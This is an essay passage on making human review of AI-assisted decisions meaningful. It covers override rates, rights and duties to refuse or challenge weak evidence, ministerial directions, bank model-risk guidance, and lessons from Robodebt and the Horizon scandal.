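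A single minimum review time would be wrong for AI-assisted decisions, because comparing two dates of birth takes seconds and reviewing a bridge design takes weeks. It would also encourage people to leave a file open until the time ran out. A better approach, suggested by the laboratory rules, would be for each organisation to measure how long its reviewers need, set a daily limit from that and keep the evidence. The UK could require something like this without a new Act, at least for particular kinds of decision, because Article 22D allows the government to make regulations on when human involvement counts as meaningful. A minister could use them to exclude reviews by people whose caseload leaves no time to read the file.

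### What override rates can show

Suppose an inspector from the regulator visits the benefits office to find out whether the approvers really decide. She is likely to ask first for the override rate, the share of recommendations that approvers reject. She can conclude little from it unless she also knows how often the system is wrong, even though the rate is easy to obtain and seems to measure independence directly.

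If she does know that, the override rate gives her a minimum for the mistakes that got through. Call the system's error rate *e* and the override rate *o*. Even if every override is correct, approvers cannot have caught more errors than they made overrides, so the share of all cases in which they missed an error is at least

e − o

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and approvers override it in 2%, they let through mistakes in at least 3% of cases, or 60 a day. The inspector can calculate this without reading any case files.

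A complete absence of overrides can also be strong evidence, if there are enough cases. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, an approver who catches 60% of its errors should override at least 3% of its recommendations. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that this approver finds nothing to override in a day's 400 files is about one in 200,000. The absence of overrides is weaker evidence when the system is more accurate. At an error rate of 1%, an equally good approver would go 100 files without an override 55% of the time.

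A healthy-looking override rate proves much less. Imagine approvers who reject 5% of recommendations at random to look independent. They make 100 overrides a day, the same as the number of wrong recommendations, but on average only five of those overrides correct a wrong recommendation. The other 95 reject correct ones, and 95 wrong recommendations still go through, so the office makes 190 wrong decisions a day instead of the 100 it would make by accepting every recommendation. An inspector who compared only the override rate with the error rate would see 5% for both and think that review was working perfectly.

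An overall override rate can also hide the pattern that the ICO found among employers. Suppose software rates 1,000 job applicants, marking 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager rejects 30 of the green candidates, changes the result for 20 of the amber ones and rejects every red one unread. Her override rate is 5% overall but zero for the 700 red candidates. An inspector should therefore ask for the rate at each score, especially the scores that count against applicants.

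Whether approvers override wrong outputs more often than right ones is more informative than their overall override rate. The Allegheny County workers did this to some extent, since they declined wrongly marked calls more often than marked calls as a whole. That comparison was possible only because the county later discovered a fault. The benefits office could make the same comparison at any time with test files or independently decided samples.

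The same comparison would help a court decide whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If staff agree with the score in 97% of cases, they may be copying it, or the score may be good and they may have reached the same answer themselves. The court could tell which by looking at what staff do when a payslip or a phone call contradicts the score.

Other records can rule out proper review more easily than they can prove it. If half of the office's approvals take under eight seconds, nobody read those files. An approver who takes 12 minutes may have read the file or spent the time on something else. Discipline and pay records, like those the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over in the nH Predict case, can help explain a low override rate.

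The claimant herself can find out only part of this. Rijo describes a February 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. If they claim a trade secret, they must put that claim to the authority or court and can't simply refuse to explain. A claimant in the EU could use that right to an explanation to learn how the software had matched her earnings, but only if the decision was automated. If the office insists that a person decided, she first has to show otherwise, and the evidence is in the office's logs.

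The record of human involvement that the ICO wants organisations to keep could therefore settle many of these disputes, if it describes what the approver did. A tick beside "reviewed by officer" is no more evidence of review than the click that approved the decision, whereas a tribunal can question the approver about a note that she opened the earnings record, compared the dates of birth and rang the claimant. Software can also write such notes, so an inspector might start by checking whether the same sentence appears in several hundred files.

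## The right to refuse approval

An approver's note that she compared two dates of birth shows that she looked at the file, but it doesn't show that she made the decision unless she could also have recorded a mismatch and kept the payment running.

An approval is a sign that the approver found the recommendation sound, as a tribunal assumes, only if she would have refused an unsound one. Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and benefits approvers catch 60% of the errors and mistakenly refuse 2% of the correct recommendations. Then 2.1% of the recommendations they approve are wrong. If the software doesn't let them refuse, that figure is 5% however carefully they read. If they are reprimanded for refusing, and so approve three in four of the recommendations they would otherwise have refused, it is 4.3%.

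An approver who cannot refuse may still have made a judgement. Like Jones in Frankfurt's example, she might have read the file and agreed, and she could deserve credit or blame for that. But her approval looks the same as that of a colleague who disagreed and clicked anyway, so a forum cannot tell from the approval whether either of them agreed. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers are meant to be able to override an output, but the article does not protect them from a reprimand for doing so.

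### Grounds for refusal

An approver can have quite different reasons for refusing, and each calls for a different response from the office.

| Reason | Example | What would let her approve |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is wrong | The earnings record has a stranger's date of birth | A different recommendation |
| The evidence is too thin | The record has no date of birth, and the claimant shares her name with someone else | A payslip or a phone call |
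| The approver lacks one of the four conditions | She has 400 files and six hours | Fewer files or more approvers |

An approver who says that a decision is wrong should be able to point to the fact that makes it wrong. An approver who says that there is not enough evidence is claiming only that she can't tell whether the decision is right. For example, if an office wants to stop a benefit payment because of earnings attributed to the claimant, she may not know whether the earnings are the claimant's. She shouldn't have to prove that they aren't, because the office is the one seeking to stop the payment.

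Whether an approver meets the conditions for accountability does not depend on the merits of any particular file. An approver who has never dealt with self-employed claimants lacks the competence to judge their accounts, even if the system is right about all of them. If the daily volume is too high, every file is affected, so a single objection to the manager makes more sense than 400 separate refusals.

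Many screens would hide these differences. If the only buttons are "stop" and "continue", an approver with doubts has to press "continue" and so claim more than she knows. If a payslip later shows that the earnings were the claimant's, the office will count her refusal as a mistake, although she was right to refuse on the evidence she had. A third button, "not enough evidence", would be an easy fix.

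### The engineer's duty to refuse

American engineers have a duty, as well as a right, to refuse approval. Under the NSPE (2021) code of ethics, they may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. If AI software drafts plans for a footbridge with a handrail lower than the standard allows, the engineer may not complete, sign or seal them. She can ask for a higher handrail, but if the client insists on the low one, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

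The code also forbids an engineer to sign plans on a subject in which she lacks competence, or plans that were not prepared under her direction and control. The second rule reflects the idea behind responsible charge. The code has no separate rule on thin evidence, but an engineer who cannot tell whether a plan meets the standard has no basis for approving it as compliant.

An engineer's refusal is effective because the client needs a seal and every other licensed engineer has similar duties. But the benefits manager can give the file to the next approver. If each of the five approvers independently has a 60% chance of catching a given mistake, the chance that all five refuse is about 8%, so a manager who keeps asking will get a wrong recommendation approved about 92% of the time. To prevent this, the first refusal has to stay on the file where the next approver will see it.

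An engineer who refuses approval and withdraws gives up the fee, and an employee may lose her job. The study guide that NSPE prints with the code lists the possible loss of "employment, a client or worse" among the first things for engineers to consider in an ethical dilemma. The code imposes the duty to refuse but does not compensate anyone who suffers for carrying it out.

### Stop-work authority

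Hazardous industries give people without a professional licence the power to refuse. US rules for offshore oil and gas require operators to give this power to everyone on a facility. The full rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Anyone at the facility has the responsibility and authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task that creates an imminent risk. The risk must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. People who are told to stop must do so at once, and the person in charge of the job makes sure that the work stops safely. Work can resume when the person with ultimate authority over the facility decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and someone must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Operators have to train new staff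 in the procedure and review it at safety meetings.

Stopping is therefore easier than restarting. A worker who smells gas can stop work without first proving there is a leak or filling in a form. The benefits office does the opposite, since agreeing takes one click and overriding takes ten minutes of paperwork. It could copy the offshore rule by letting an approver use one click to hold a decision to stop someone's payments, and asking whoever releases the decision to write down why.

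The rule covers only imminent and serious danger, and a wrongly stopped benefit payment would rarely qualify. That limit is sensible where stopping work is expensive and everybody present can do it. It also means the rule offers no model for an approver who merely thinks the evidence is poor.

### The accounting officer and the ministerial direction

British central government has a procedure that does cover poor evidence. Each department has an accounting officer, normally its top civil servant, who is personally accountable to Parliament for how it uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's rulebook on spending, gives accounting officers four standards to apply. A proposal must be regular (it has a legal basis and the necessary authority), proper, feasible and good value for money. The procedure applies when a minister wants something that falls short of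 these standards.

1. The officer tells the minister which standard the proposal does not meet.
2. They consider whether a change to the proposal would solve the problem.
3. If it would not, and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer asks for a written direction.
4. The minister gives the direction, and the officer carries it out "without further ado".
5. The officer promptly sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the head of the National Audit Office, among others, and publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires confidentiality.

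According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the officer then implements the decision but the minister bears responsibility for it. The officer should still try to bring the policy back within the standards, and if circumstances change, she must consider whether she needs a new direction. A direction cannot make an unlawful act lawful.

A case from February 2026 shows how this works when the evidence is incomplete. The government wanted to pay a special severance package to Chris Wormald, who was leaving as Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer, wrote in *Letter from Cat Little CB* (2026) that the payment would be regular and feasible. But it was more than his contract required, and given the complex legal position and the information to be considered, she could not conclude whether it was value for money. She also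 raised a conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Secretary manages permanent secretaries like her. She asked for a direction on both grounds.

In his reply of the same date, *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB* (Starmer, 2026), the prime minister said he was satisfied that the payment met the public interest and directed her to proceed. This recorded her doubt without causing delay, and he now has to answer any objection that the payment was too generous. The exchange did not improve the evidence, since his letter gives no new information about the value of the settlement.

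### A direction in the benefits office

In the case of the file with no date of birth on the earnings record, the approver refuses because there is too little evidence. She writes two sentences explaining that the claimant shares her name with someone else and that a payslip would settle the matter. The manager can then wait for the payslip or change the decision, for instance by continuing the payment while a colleague rings the claimant.

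If the manager wants to stop the payment that day, she has to sign a direction and give her reasons. The approver then carries it out. The approver's objection and the manager's direction both stay on file, and a copy goes to an auditor who does not report to the manager. If the claimant appeals, the tribunal can see who decided what. The approver is responsible for making her objection accurate and clear, while the manager answers for stopping the payment.

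The manager could not use a direction to stop the payment if the record had a stranger's date of birth. Benefits law presumably does not let the office stop one person's payment because of another's earnings, and the manager's signature would not change that. The approver should refuse such an instruction.

The comparison with ministers also has a weakness. According to an article in Civil Service World, a magazine for officials, only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public money. A benefits manager has no such mandate, and if she stops a payment on weak evidence, most of the risk falls on the claimant. She has a stronger case for directing that a doubtful payment continue, because the office then bears the cost of a mistake. The office might reasonably require someone more senior to sign a direction that goes against a claimant.

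The procedure is most useful when approvers have too many files to review. The five approvers have time to review only 150 of the day's files properly, so they could jointly object to approving the other 1,850. If the manager still wants those files decided, she can direct that the decisions go ahead without review. She would then be accountable for about 90 wrong recommendations a day, and the office would have to treat the decisions as solely automated, so she might well prefer to ask for more staff.

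### How often officials use the power

Accounting officers seldom ask for directions in ordinary times. The government's collection page, *Ministerial Directions*, lists none published between 2011 and 2014. According to the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016), the Public Accounts Committee held accounting officers to account roughly 60 times a year for much of that period. The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 directions in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. These counts may be too low, because the government does not publish information on confidential directions, as the Treasury minister Murray told Parliament (*Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

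A low number of directions might mean that the power works, because a minister who knows that the officer could ask for one, and that Parliament would see it, may drop a poor proposal early. The National Audit Office accepts that this can happen but says there is no way of knowing how systematically it does.

Several expensive failures suggest that the threat often does not work. In *Challenging ministers is still seen as damaging to a civil servant's career*, a piece for the audit office, Higgins (2016) wrote that directions tended to involve fairly small sums, while large projects that raised clear value-for-money concerns generally went ahead without one. Her examples include a project for regional fire control centres, which had cost £635 million when the government cancelled it, and an £11.4 billion NHS computer programme. The Public Accounts Committee made a similar complaint about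 the Kids Company charity and a border control programme, according to Civil Service World's *Publish accounting officers' concerns on risky policies, say MPs*.

The audit office explains that standing up to ministers is seen as bad for a civil servant's career. Higgins adds that many regard a direction as the "nuclear option". This is evidence of what officials believe, but it does not establish that people who asked for directions suffered. The audit office says its report partly reflects its own perceptions from working across the civil service. Still, the belief is enough to deter officials from asking. If the heads of government departments hesitate to use a published procedure backed by Parliament, a benefits approver is likely to hesitate more. The naviHealth case manager who says the company fired her for missing its target had less support than those department heads.

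The Treasury has since made part of the procedure routine. Accounting officers must now write an assessment against the four standards for every project in the government's major projects portfolio, and the department publishes a summary. This may make it easier for an officer to record a doubt, because doing so no longer requires a special step that everyone notices.

### What employment law protects

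Most approvers have no professional code and cannot ask for a ministerial direction. If their employer punishes them for refusing, they have to rely on employment law, which mostly protects other kinds of refusal.

The oldest protections concern physical danger. A US federal regulation protects workers who in good faith refuse a task because of a real danger of death or serious injury, if there is too little time to remove the danger through the usual channels. California's *SB 1044* separately covers disasters caused by natural forces or crime, when a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury in entering or staying on the premises. An approver at a desk is not in this kind of danger, even if the decision harms the claimant.

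British law goes a little further. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" can include the public. A hospital pharmacist who refuses to approve a potentially fatal dose recommended by software could perhaps rely on that ruling. Someone who refuses to approve a benefits decision would struggle to show that the danger was serious and imminent.

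Some laws also protect people who refuse to break the law. According to CSUDH's workplace notice *Whistleblower Protection Act*, section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation. This could help an insurance doctor who refuses to sign denials without reading them, if state rules require a proper review of each claim.

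To be protected for refusing, however, the doctor has to be right about the law. The statute in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) protects an employee who reports a suspected violation if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that there is one. It protects a refusal only if the activity "would result" in a violation, and a California appeal court read those words literally in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019). An employee who is reasonable but mistaken is therefore safer reporting the practice than refusing to take part in it, an odd incentive for someone whose job is to approve decisions.

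Whistleblower laws for AI also focus on reporting. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An approver could use it to report that her employer had appointed untrained overseers for a high-risk system, but only once the duty to train them applies, in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 87 protects her report but does not cover whether she may stop approving in the meantime.

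California's SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that develop the most advanced AI models, is narrower still and does not cover someone who merely uses a developer's model to decide benefits claims. It protects covered employees of these developers who disclose a violation of the state's rules for frontier AI, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the law for leaving unclear which employees it covers. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, according to the California Legislature's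 *SB 53*.

Legal protections for workers who are in danger, refuse to break the law or report a breach do not cover an approver who refuses to make a lawful decision because the evidence is poor. Her employer can treat the refusal as disobedience, even though questioning weak recommendations is a large part of her job. If she were dismissed in Britain, she might claim unfair dismissal, but the tribunal would ask whether the employer had acted reasonably in dismissing her, and she could lose even if she had been right about the evidence.

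An employer can close most of this gap itself by promising, in the contract or a written policy, not to penalise an approver for a reasoned refusal made in good faith, even if someone later overrules it. Without that promise, an approver takes a personal risk every time she refuses, which makes it less fair to blame her for approving.

### Paralysis, self-protection and cost

Managers reasonably worry that if any approver can halt a decision, work may pile up while people argue. The usual answer is to do nothing until somebody resolves the objection, but the office has to consider what doing nothing would mean for the person affected. If a woman already receives benefits, her payments should continue. A new claimant would be left without money, so a provisional payment would be a better default. In a hospital, waiting could be the most dangerous choice, and an approver who refuses one treatment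 may have to choose another.

Delay is a smaller problem if a named superior has to reply by a deadline, but the office must also decide what happens if the superior misses it. If silence counts as agreement with the system, the superior can overrule an approver by ignoring her, without anyone giving a reason. It is better for the default to continue and the file to go to the next person up. The prime minister's same-day reply to Little suggests that overruling someone need not take long when the question is clear.

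Another worry is that approvers will refuse in order to protect themselves. Directions do have this use. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a direction is "protection" for an official who has to appear before a select committee. If approvers can avoid blame by sending every awkward file to their manager, she may soon have hundreds of files and less than a minute for each, so she would be the one without time to decide.

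Ministerial directions used to be rare in Northern Ireland but have become more common. BBC News' *Covid-19 pandemic prompted 51 ministerial directions in NI* reports 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, compared with 36 in the previous 22 years. The pandemic accounts for 51 of the 69, but the other 18 still amount to about six a year, roughly four times the earlier rate. Officials may have become more cautious, or ministers may have made more doubtful decisions. The Northern Ireland Audit Office also counted 14 directions that had yet to receive parliamentary scrutiny, and a minister who takes over accountability for a decision has less to fear if nobody examines it.

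Requiring written reasons discourages refusals without a specific objection, because the approver has to say what is wrong or missing. "I am not comfortable with this" is not enough. HM Treasury's acid test for an accounting officer is whether she could justify the proposed activity if asked to defend it. An office can apply the same test to refusals by including them in the random sample of files that approvers have to explain. The reasons can be short, such as two sentences for a missing date of birth. A long form would again penalize approvers for disagreeing.

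The harm from a right to refuse is easier to estimate. Approvers who catch 60% of the system's 100 daily errors but wrongly refuse 4% of its correct recommendations make 60 right refusals and 76 wrong ones a day. If every refusal is final, the office makes 116 wrong decisions a day, compared with 100 if it followed the system every time.

If a superior spends ten minutes on each refusal, and overturns half of the wrong ones and mistakenly a tenth of the right ones, the number of wrong decisions falls to 84. This takes 1,360 minutes a day, or about four more people. The office would be paying them to correct its approvers' mistakes as well as its software's, and with these figures, the second look is what makes human review worthwhile. The benefit disappears if the superior overturns every refusal, because the office is then back to the system's 100 mistakes.

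The choice of who can overrule a refusal therefore matters. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing files quickly has a reason to overrule refusals, and if she also writes the approvers' appraisals, they have a reason not to refuse. The office could give this power to someone outside her team, and have that person check each year whether approvers who often refuse get worse appraisals than equally accurate colleagues who rarely refuse.

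## The duty to challenge weak evidence

A right to refuse protects claimants only from mistakes that somebody has noticed. An approver who never opens the earnings record sees no reason to refuse, so she could have generous refusal rights for years and never use them. Engineer A was free to refuse to seal the groundwater plans but had no objection to raise after a cursory review.

Someone therefore needs a duty to check the evidence. If the approver has that duty, a tribunal can ask why she didn't open the record, and "I saw nothing wrong" is no longer a good answer. The duty also has to belong to a particular person. If the benefits office tells all five approvers to watch for faults in the matching software, each can assume that another has already reported them. The duty is fair only if the office gives that person enough time to carry it out.

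### What makes evidence weak

Evidence for an AI output is weak if it would look much the same whether the output were right or wrong. The output may still be right, but the approver can't tell from that evidence.

| Weakness | Example in the benefits office | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| No traceable source | The screen shows "undeclared income" with no record behind it | A link to the record |
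| No testing on the relevant population | The provider tested the system on employees, and the claimant is self-employed | A test on self-employed claimants |
| Stale or missing inputs | The system used March's earnings, and she lost her job in June | A recent payslip |
| Confidence without calibration | The screen shows "95% certain" on every file | A comparison of stated confidence with results |
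| Confirmations that share one origin | The earnings figure and the fraud warning both come from one payroll record | A source that doesn't depend on that record |

Gaps in testing are easy to overlook when the overall test was large. Suppose the provider tested the system on 1,000 claimants, of whom 20 were self-employed, and the system made no mistakes on those 20. A system that gets 14% of self-employed claimants wrong would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

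A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the outputs it marks as 90% certain are correct. The benefits system is right in 95% of cases, so a label of "95% certain" on every file is accurate on average. But that figure is far too high for the 250 daily files with shared names, where the system is right only 68% of the time.

A shared origin is probably the hardest weakness to spot, because sources that agree look like strong evidence even when they all rely on the same record. Three independent sources that are each wrong in 5% of cases will all be wrong in about one case in 8,000, but if all three copy the same payroll record, they will all be wrong in one case in 20. A second AI system that checks the first adds little if it reads the same record.

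### A challenge, step by step

Suppose the system recommends stopping a claimant's payment because she earned £1,400 in May. The approver's screen shows the same earnings and a fraud warning. The claimant shares her name with someone else in the earnings database.

1. *State the claim.* "She earned too much in May" contains three claims: that somebody earned £1,400, that the somebody was this claimant, and that the money counts against this benefit. The approver has no reason to doubt the first or the third, so she challenges the second.
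2. *Find its support.* The recommendation, the earnings figure and the fraud warning all come from one supermarket's payroll record. The software matched it by name, and it has no date of birth.
3. *Say what would change the decision.* The approver writes that she will continue the payment if the supermarket's employee has a different National Insurance number, the UK's personal tax and benefits number, and stop it if the number is the same. She does this before she looks, because afterwards it is easy to read almost any answer as support for the recommendation.
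4. *Test that.* She asks the supermarket for the number and holds the decision until it replies. The number is different.
5. *Record the answer.* She notes the claim, the test and the result, continues the payment, and tells her manager that the software is matching records without a date of birth.

The approver could have rung the claimant and asked whether the earnings were hers, but a denial would have been weak evidence of a mistake, because many people who had hidden their earnings would also say no. If 95% of wrongly matched claimants deny the earnings, and so do 60% of those who really earned the money, a denial on a shared-name file raises the chance of a mistake from 32% to only 43%. The call would have been more useful if the approver had asked for a payslip.

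The approver should also record challenges that end up supporting the system. If she recorded only the mistakes she found, the file would make the system look nearly always wrong.

She can't test the system on self-employed claimants or check its calibration, because she sees only her own files and rarely learns how those cases turned out. The office needs someone else to challenge the system itself.

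### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and a faulty model can damage thousands of decisions at once. Since 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), have asked banks for "effective challenge" of these models. Their guidance, SR 11-7, defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

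"Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management", issued by US banking regulators in 2011, says that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have stronger incentives when they are separate from the people who built the model and when their pay doesn't suffer for finding fault. They also need the technical skill to analyse and criticise the model, and enough influence to get the faults they find fixed. That influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

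On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the concept of effective challenge but words it slightly differently. Challengers need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. The definition no longer includes incentives. The agencies mention them later as a possible conflict between the groups that develop and validate models, but no longer discuss challengers' pay.

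Several other parts of the new text would suit the benefits office. Banks should consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions, which is the problem of shared origins on a larger scale. They should also validate models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code. The agencies expect business managers to question a model's methods, particularly when its results are unexpected. An organisation also has to test results that look normal, because an ordinary-looking figure for May's earnings surprises nobody.

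The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls for them through their own risk management. If a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications and a statistical model to score them, the guidance covers the score but not the summary, although a mistake in the summary could affect the score. Novelty is usually a reason to challenge a tool more, but the exclusion has a practical case, since a bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones and has no equally simple way to grade a summary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

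The new guidance is also explicitly optional. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act when poor management of model risk results in violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was guidance too, but someone challenging a model could use it to warn a reluctant executive that the bank's examiners might object. Now the challenger has to persuade the executive that the model itself is dangerous enough to matter.

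The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies justify this by saying that banks differ and that heavy validation of a minor model wastes effort. That seems right for minor models, and the agencies still recommend more rigorous oversight of important ones. But independent challengers cost money and delay projects, so a bank under pressure will be tempted to cut them, and the promise of no criticism makes that easier.

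### Auditors and missing evidence

Auditors have a duty to question evidence even when they have no particular reason to doubt it. International auditing standards require professional scepticism, defined as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement, and critical assessment of the evidence. Auditors need not assume that the client is lying, but the standards generally treat evidence from independent outside sources as more reliable than the client's own. For example, an auditor can write to the bank to confirm a client's balance.

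Unlike most approvers, an auditor can declare that there isn't enough evidence to say whether the accounts are right. This is called disclaiming an opinion, and auditors do it when the possible effects of the missing evidence on the accounts are both material and pervasive. An auditor who concludes that the accounts are wrong gives an adverse opinion instead. In November 2024 the head of the UK's National Audit Office disclaimed an opinion on the 2022–23 accounts for the whole public sector, mainly because only about a tenth of England's local authorities had supplied audited figures.

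For an approver, the equivalent would be the "not enough evidence" button. The comparison is imperfect because a government can publish accounts with a disclaimer attached, while a benefit payment has to continue or stop in the meantime. Auditing also shows that a duty of scepticism isn't enough without the right incentives. Companies pay their own auditors, and audit regulators have repeatedly complained that auditors too readily accept what management tells them.

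### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people raise doubts and nobody has to resolve them. From 2015 the government used an automated process, though not modern AI, to compare what benefit recipients had reported with tax records, and to demand money back from those who seemed to have under-reported. Recipients had to report their income each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual total. The scheme therefore divided the total evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging.

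Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight when she truthfully reported no income. The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, which often excludes people who claim benefits for part of a year. A single payslip could have exposed the mistake. Officials commonly obtained such records from employers before the scheme, but under Robodebt, recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

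Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme and reported in July 2023. She found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal to Cabinet still said that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, rejected debts based on averaging, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging had no proper legal basis, but the department never had the advice finalised. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

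By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021.

Nearly every step of a proper challenge took place. Lawyers identified the claim and found its support doubtful, and a tribunal tested it. But nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to record an answer. A rule against issuing debts while the legal question was open would have changed that by giving the department a reason to finish the draft advice.

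### The Horizon cases

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable for the shortfalls. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and that more than £1.7 billion had been paid to 14,000 people by 30 September 2026.

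The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and, in many cases, the prosecutor, so it had little incentive to doubt the figures. Many subpostmasters remember helpline staff telling them nobody else was having the problem. Each subpostmaster could see only their own branch's accounts, but the Post Office could have compared complaints from all the branches.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, has concluded that some senior and junior employees knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, according to The Independent. He published the first volume of his report in July 2025. In July 2026, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes, which will deal with how the scandal happened.

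The courts also had a legal reason not to look for faults in the software. Section 69 of a 1984 Act had required proof that a computer was working properly before its output could be used as evidence. Parliament repealed the section, following what Computer Weekly reports was a recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. *The Data Bill*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. To rebut it, a subpostmaster had to show a fault in software whose error logs belonged to other people.

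Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on the presumption. In March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish it, and the debate is transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*. The amendment would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

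The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression from a meeting that the minister wanted to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Baroness Kidron asked how, under any new process, someone accused on the evidence of a faulty system would make her case without proper access to that system.

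The ministry has an argument for caution. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, quotes its view that the wrongful convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. Requiring extra proof could also slow down trials that involve nothing more complicated than a text message. But the presumption made those failures less risky for the Post Office. If prosecutors had had to show that Horizon was reliable, withholding its fault records would have been less likely to help them win.

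Even the amendment would not always have been enough. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, some to avoid a more serious charge, so the Horizon figures might have counted as unchallenged. A right to challenge evidence is of limited use to a frightened defendant who has been told that the computer is never wrong, so she needs a prosecutor who is obliged to check the evidence before charging her.

Probable Futures, an academic research project, proposes putting the burden of proof on the prosecution and scrutinising complex probabilistic systems more closely than simple regulated devices. The scheme would have to avoid treating all familiar software as safe, because Horizon looked routine.

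American rule-makers have had similar trouble with AI evidence. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a proposed federal rule would apply the tests for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert. The output would have to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Critics feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts they would need. In June 2026 the committee responsible sent the proposal back for revision.

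Neither scandal depended on sophisticated software, and it is unclear whether either system would have faced effective challenge under the new US banking guidance. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method and exclude simple arithmetic, which is all that income averaging involves. They also exclude rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which covers much of what an accounting system does. A duty to challenge should therefore depend much more on what a wrong output would do to someone than on how sophisticated the system is.

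### Why people keep quiet

People often fail to challenge instructions they have good reason to doubt. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give 20 milligrams of a drug whose label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Twenty-one of them started to do so before an observer stopped them.

Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 and got a different result. The order was for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and they could talk to colleagues. Sixteen of the 18 nurses did not follow it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which change mattered, and both are small and old. But they fit the idea that people challenge more readily when they know the subject and can ask somebody whether their doubt is reasonable. The benefits office could easily let an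 approver show a doubtful file to a colleague, as long as it doesn't count the conversation as lost time.

Employees often seem to keep concerns to themselves, even without an emergency. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. They worried that they would be seen as troublemakers or would damage relationships, and some thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and depended on people's memories, so the figure is not an estimate for workers in general.

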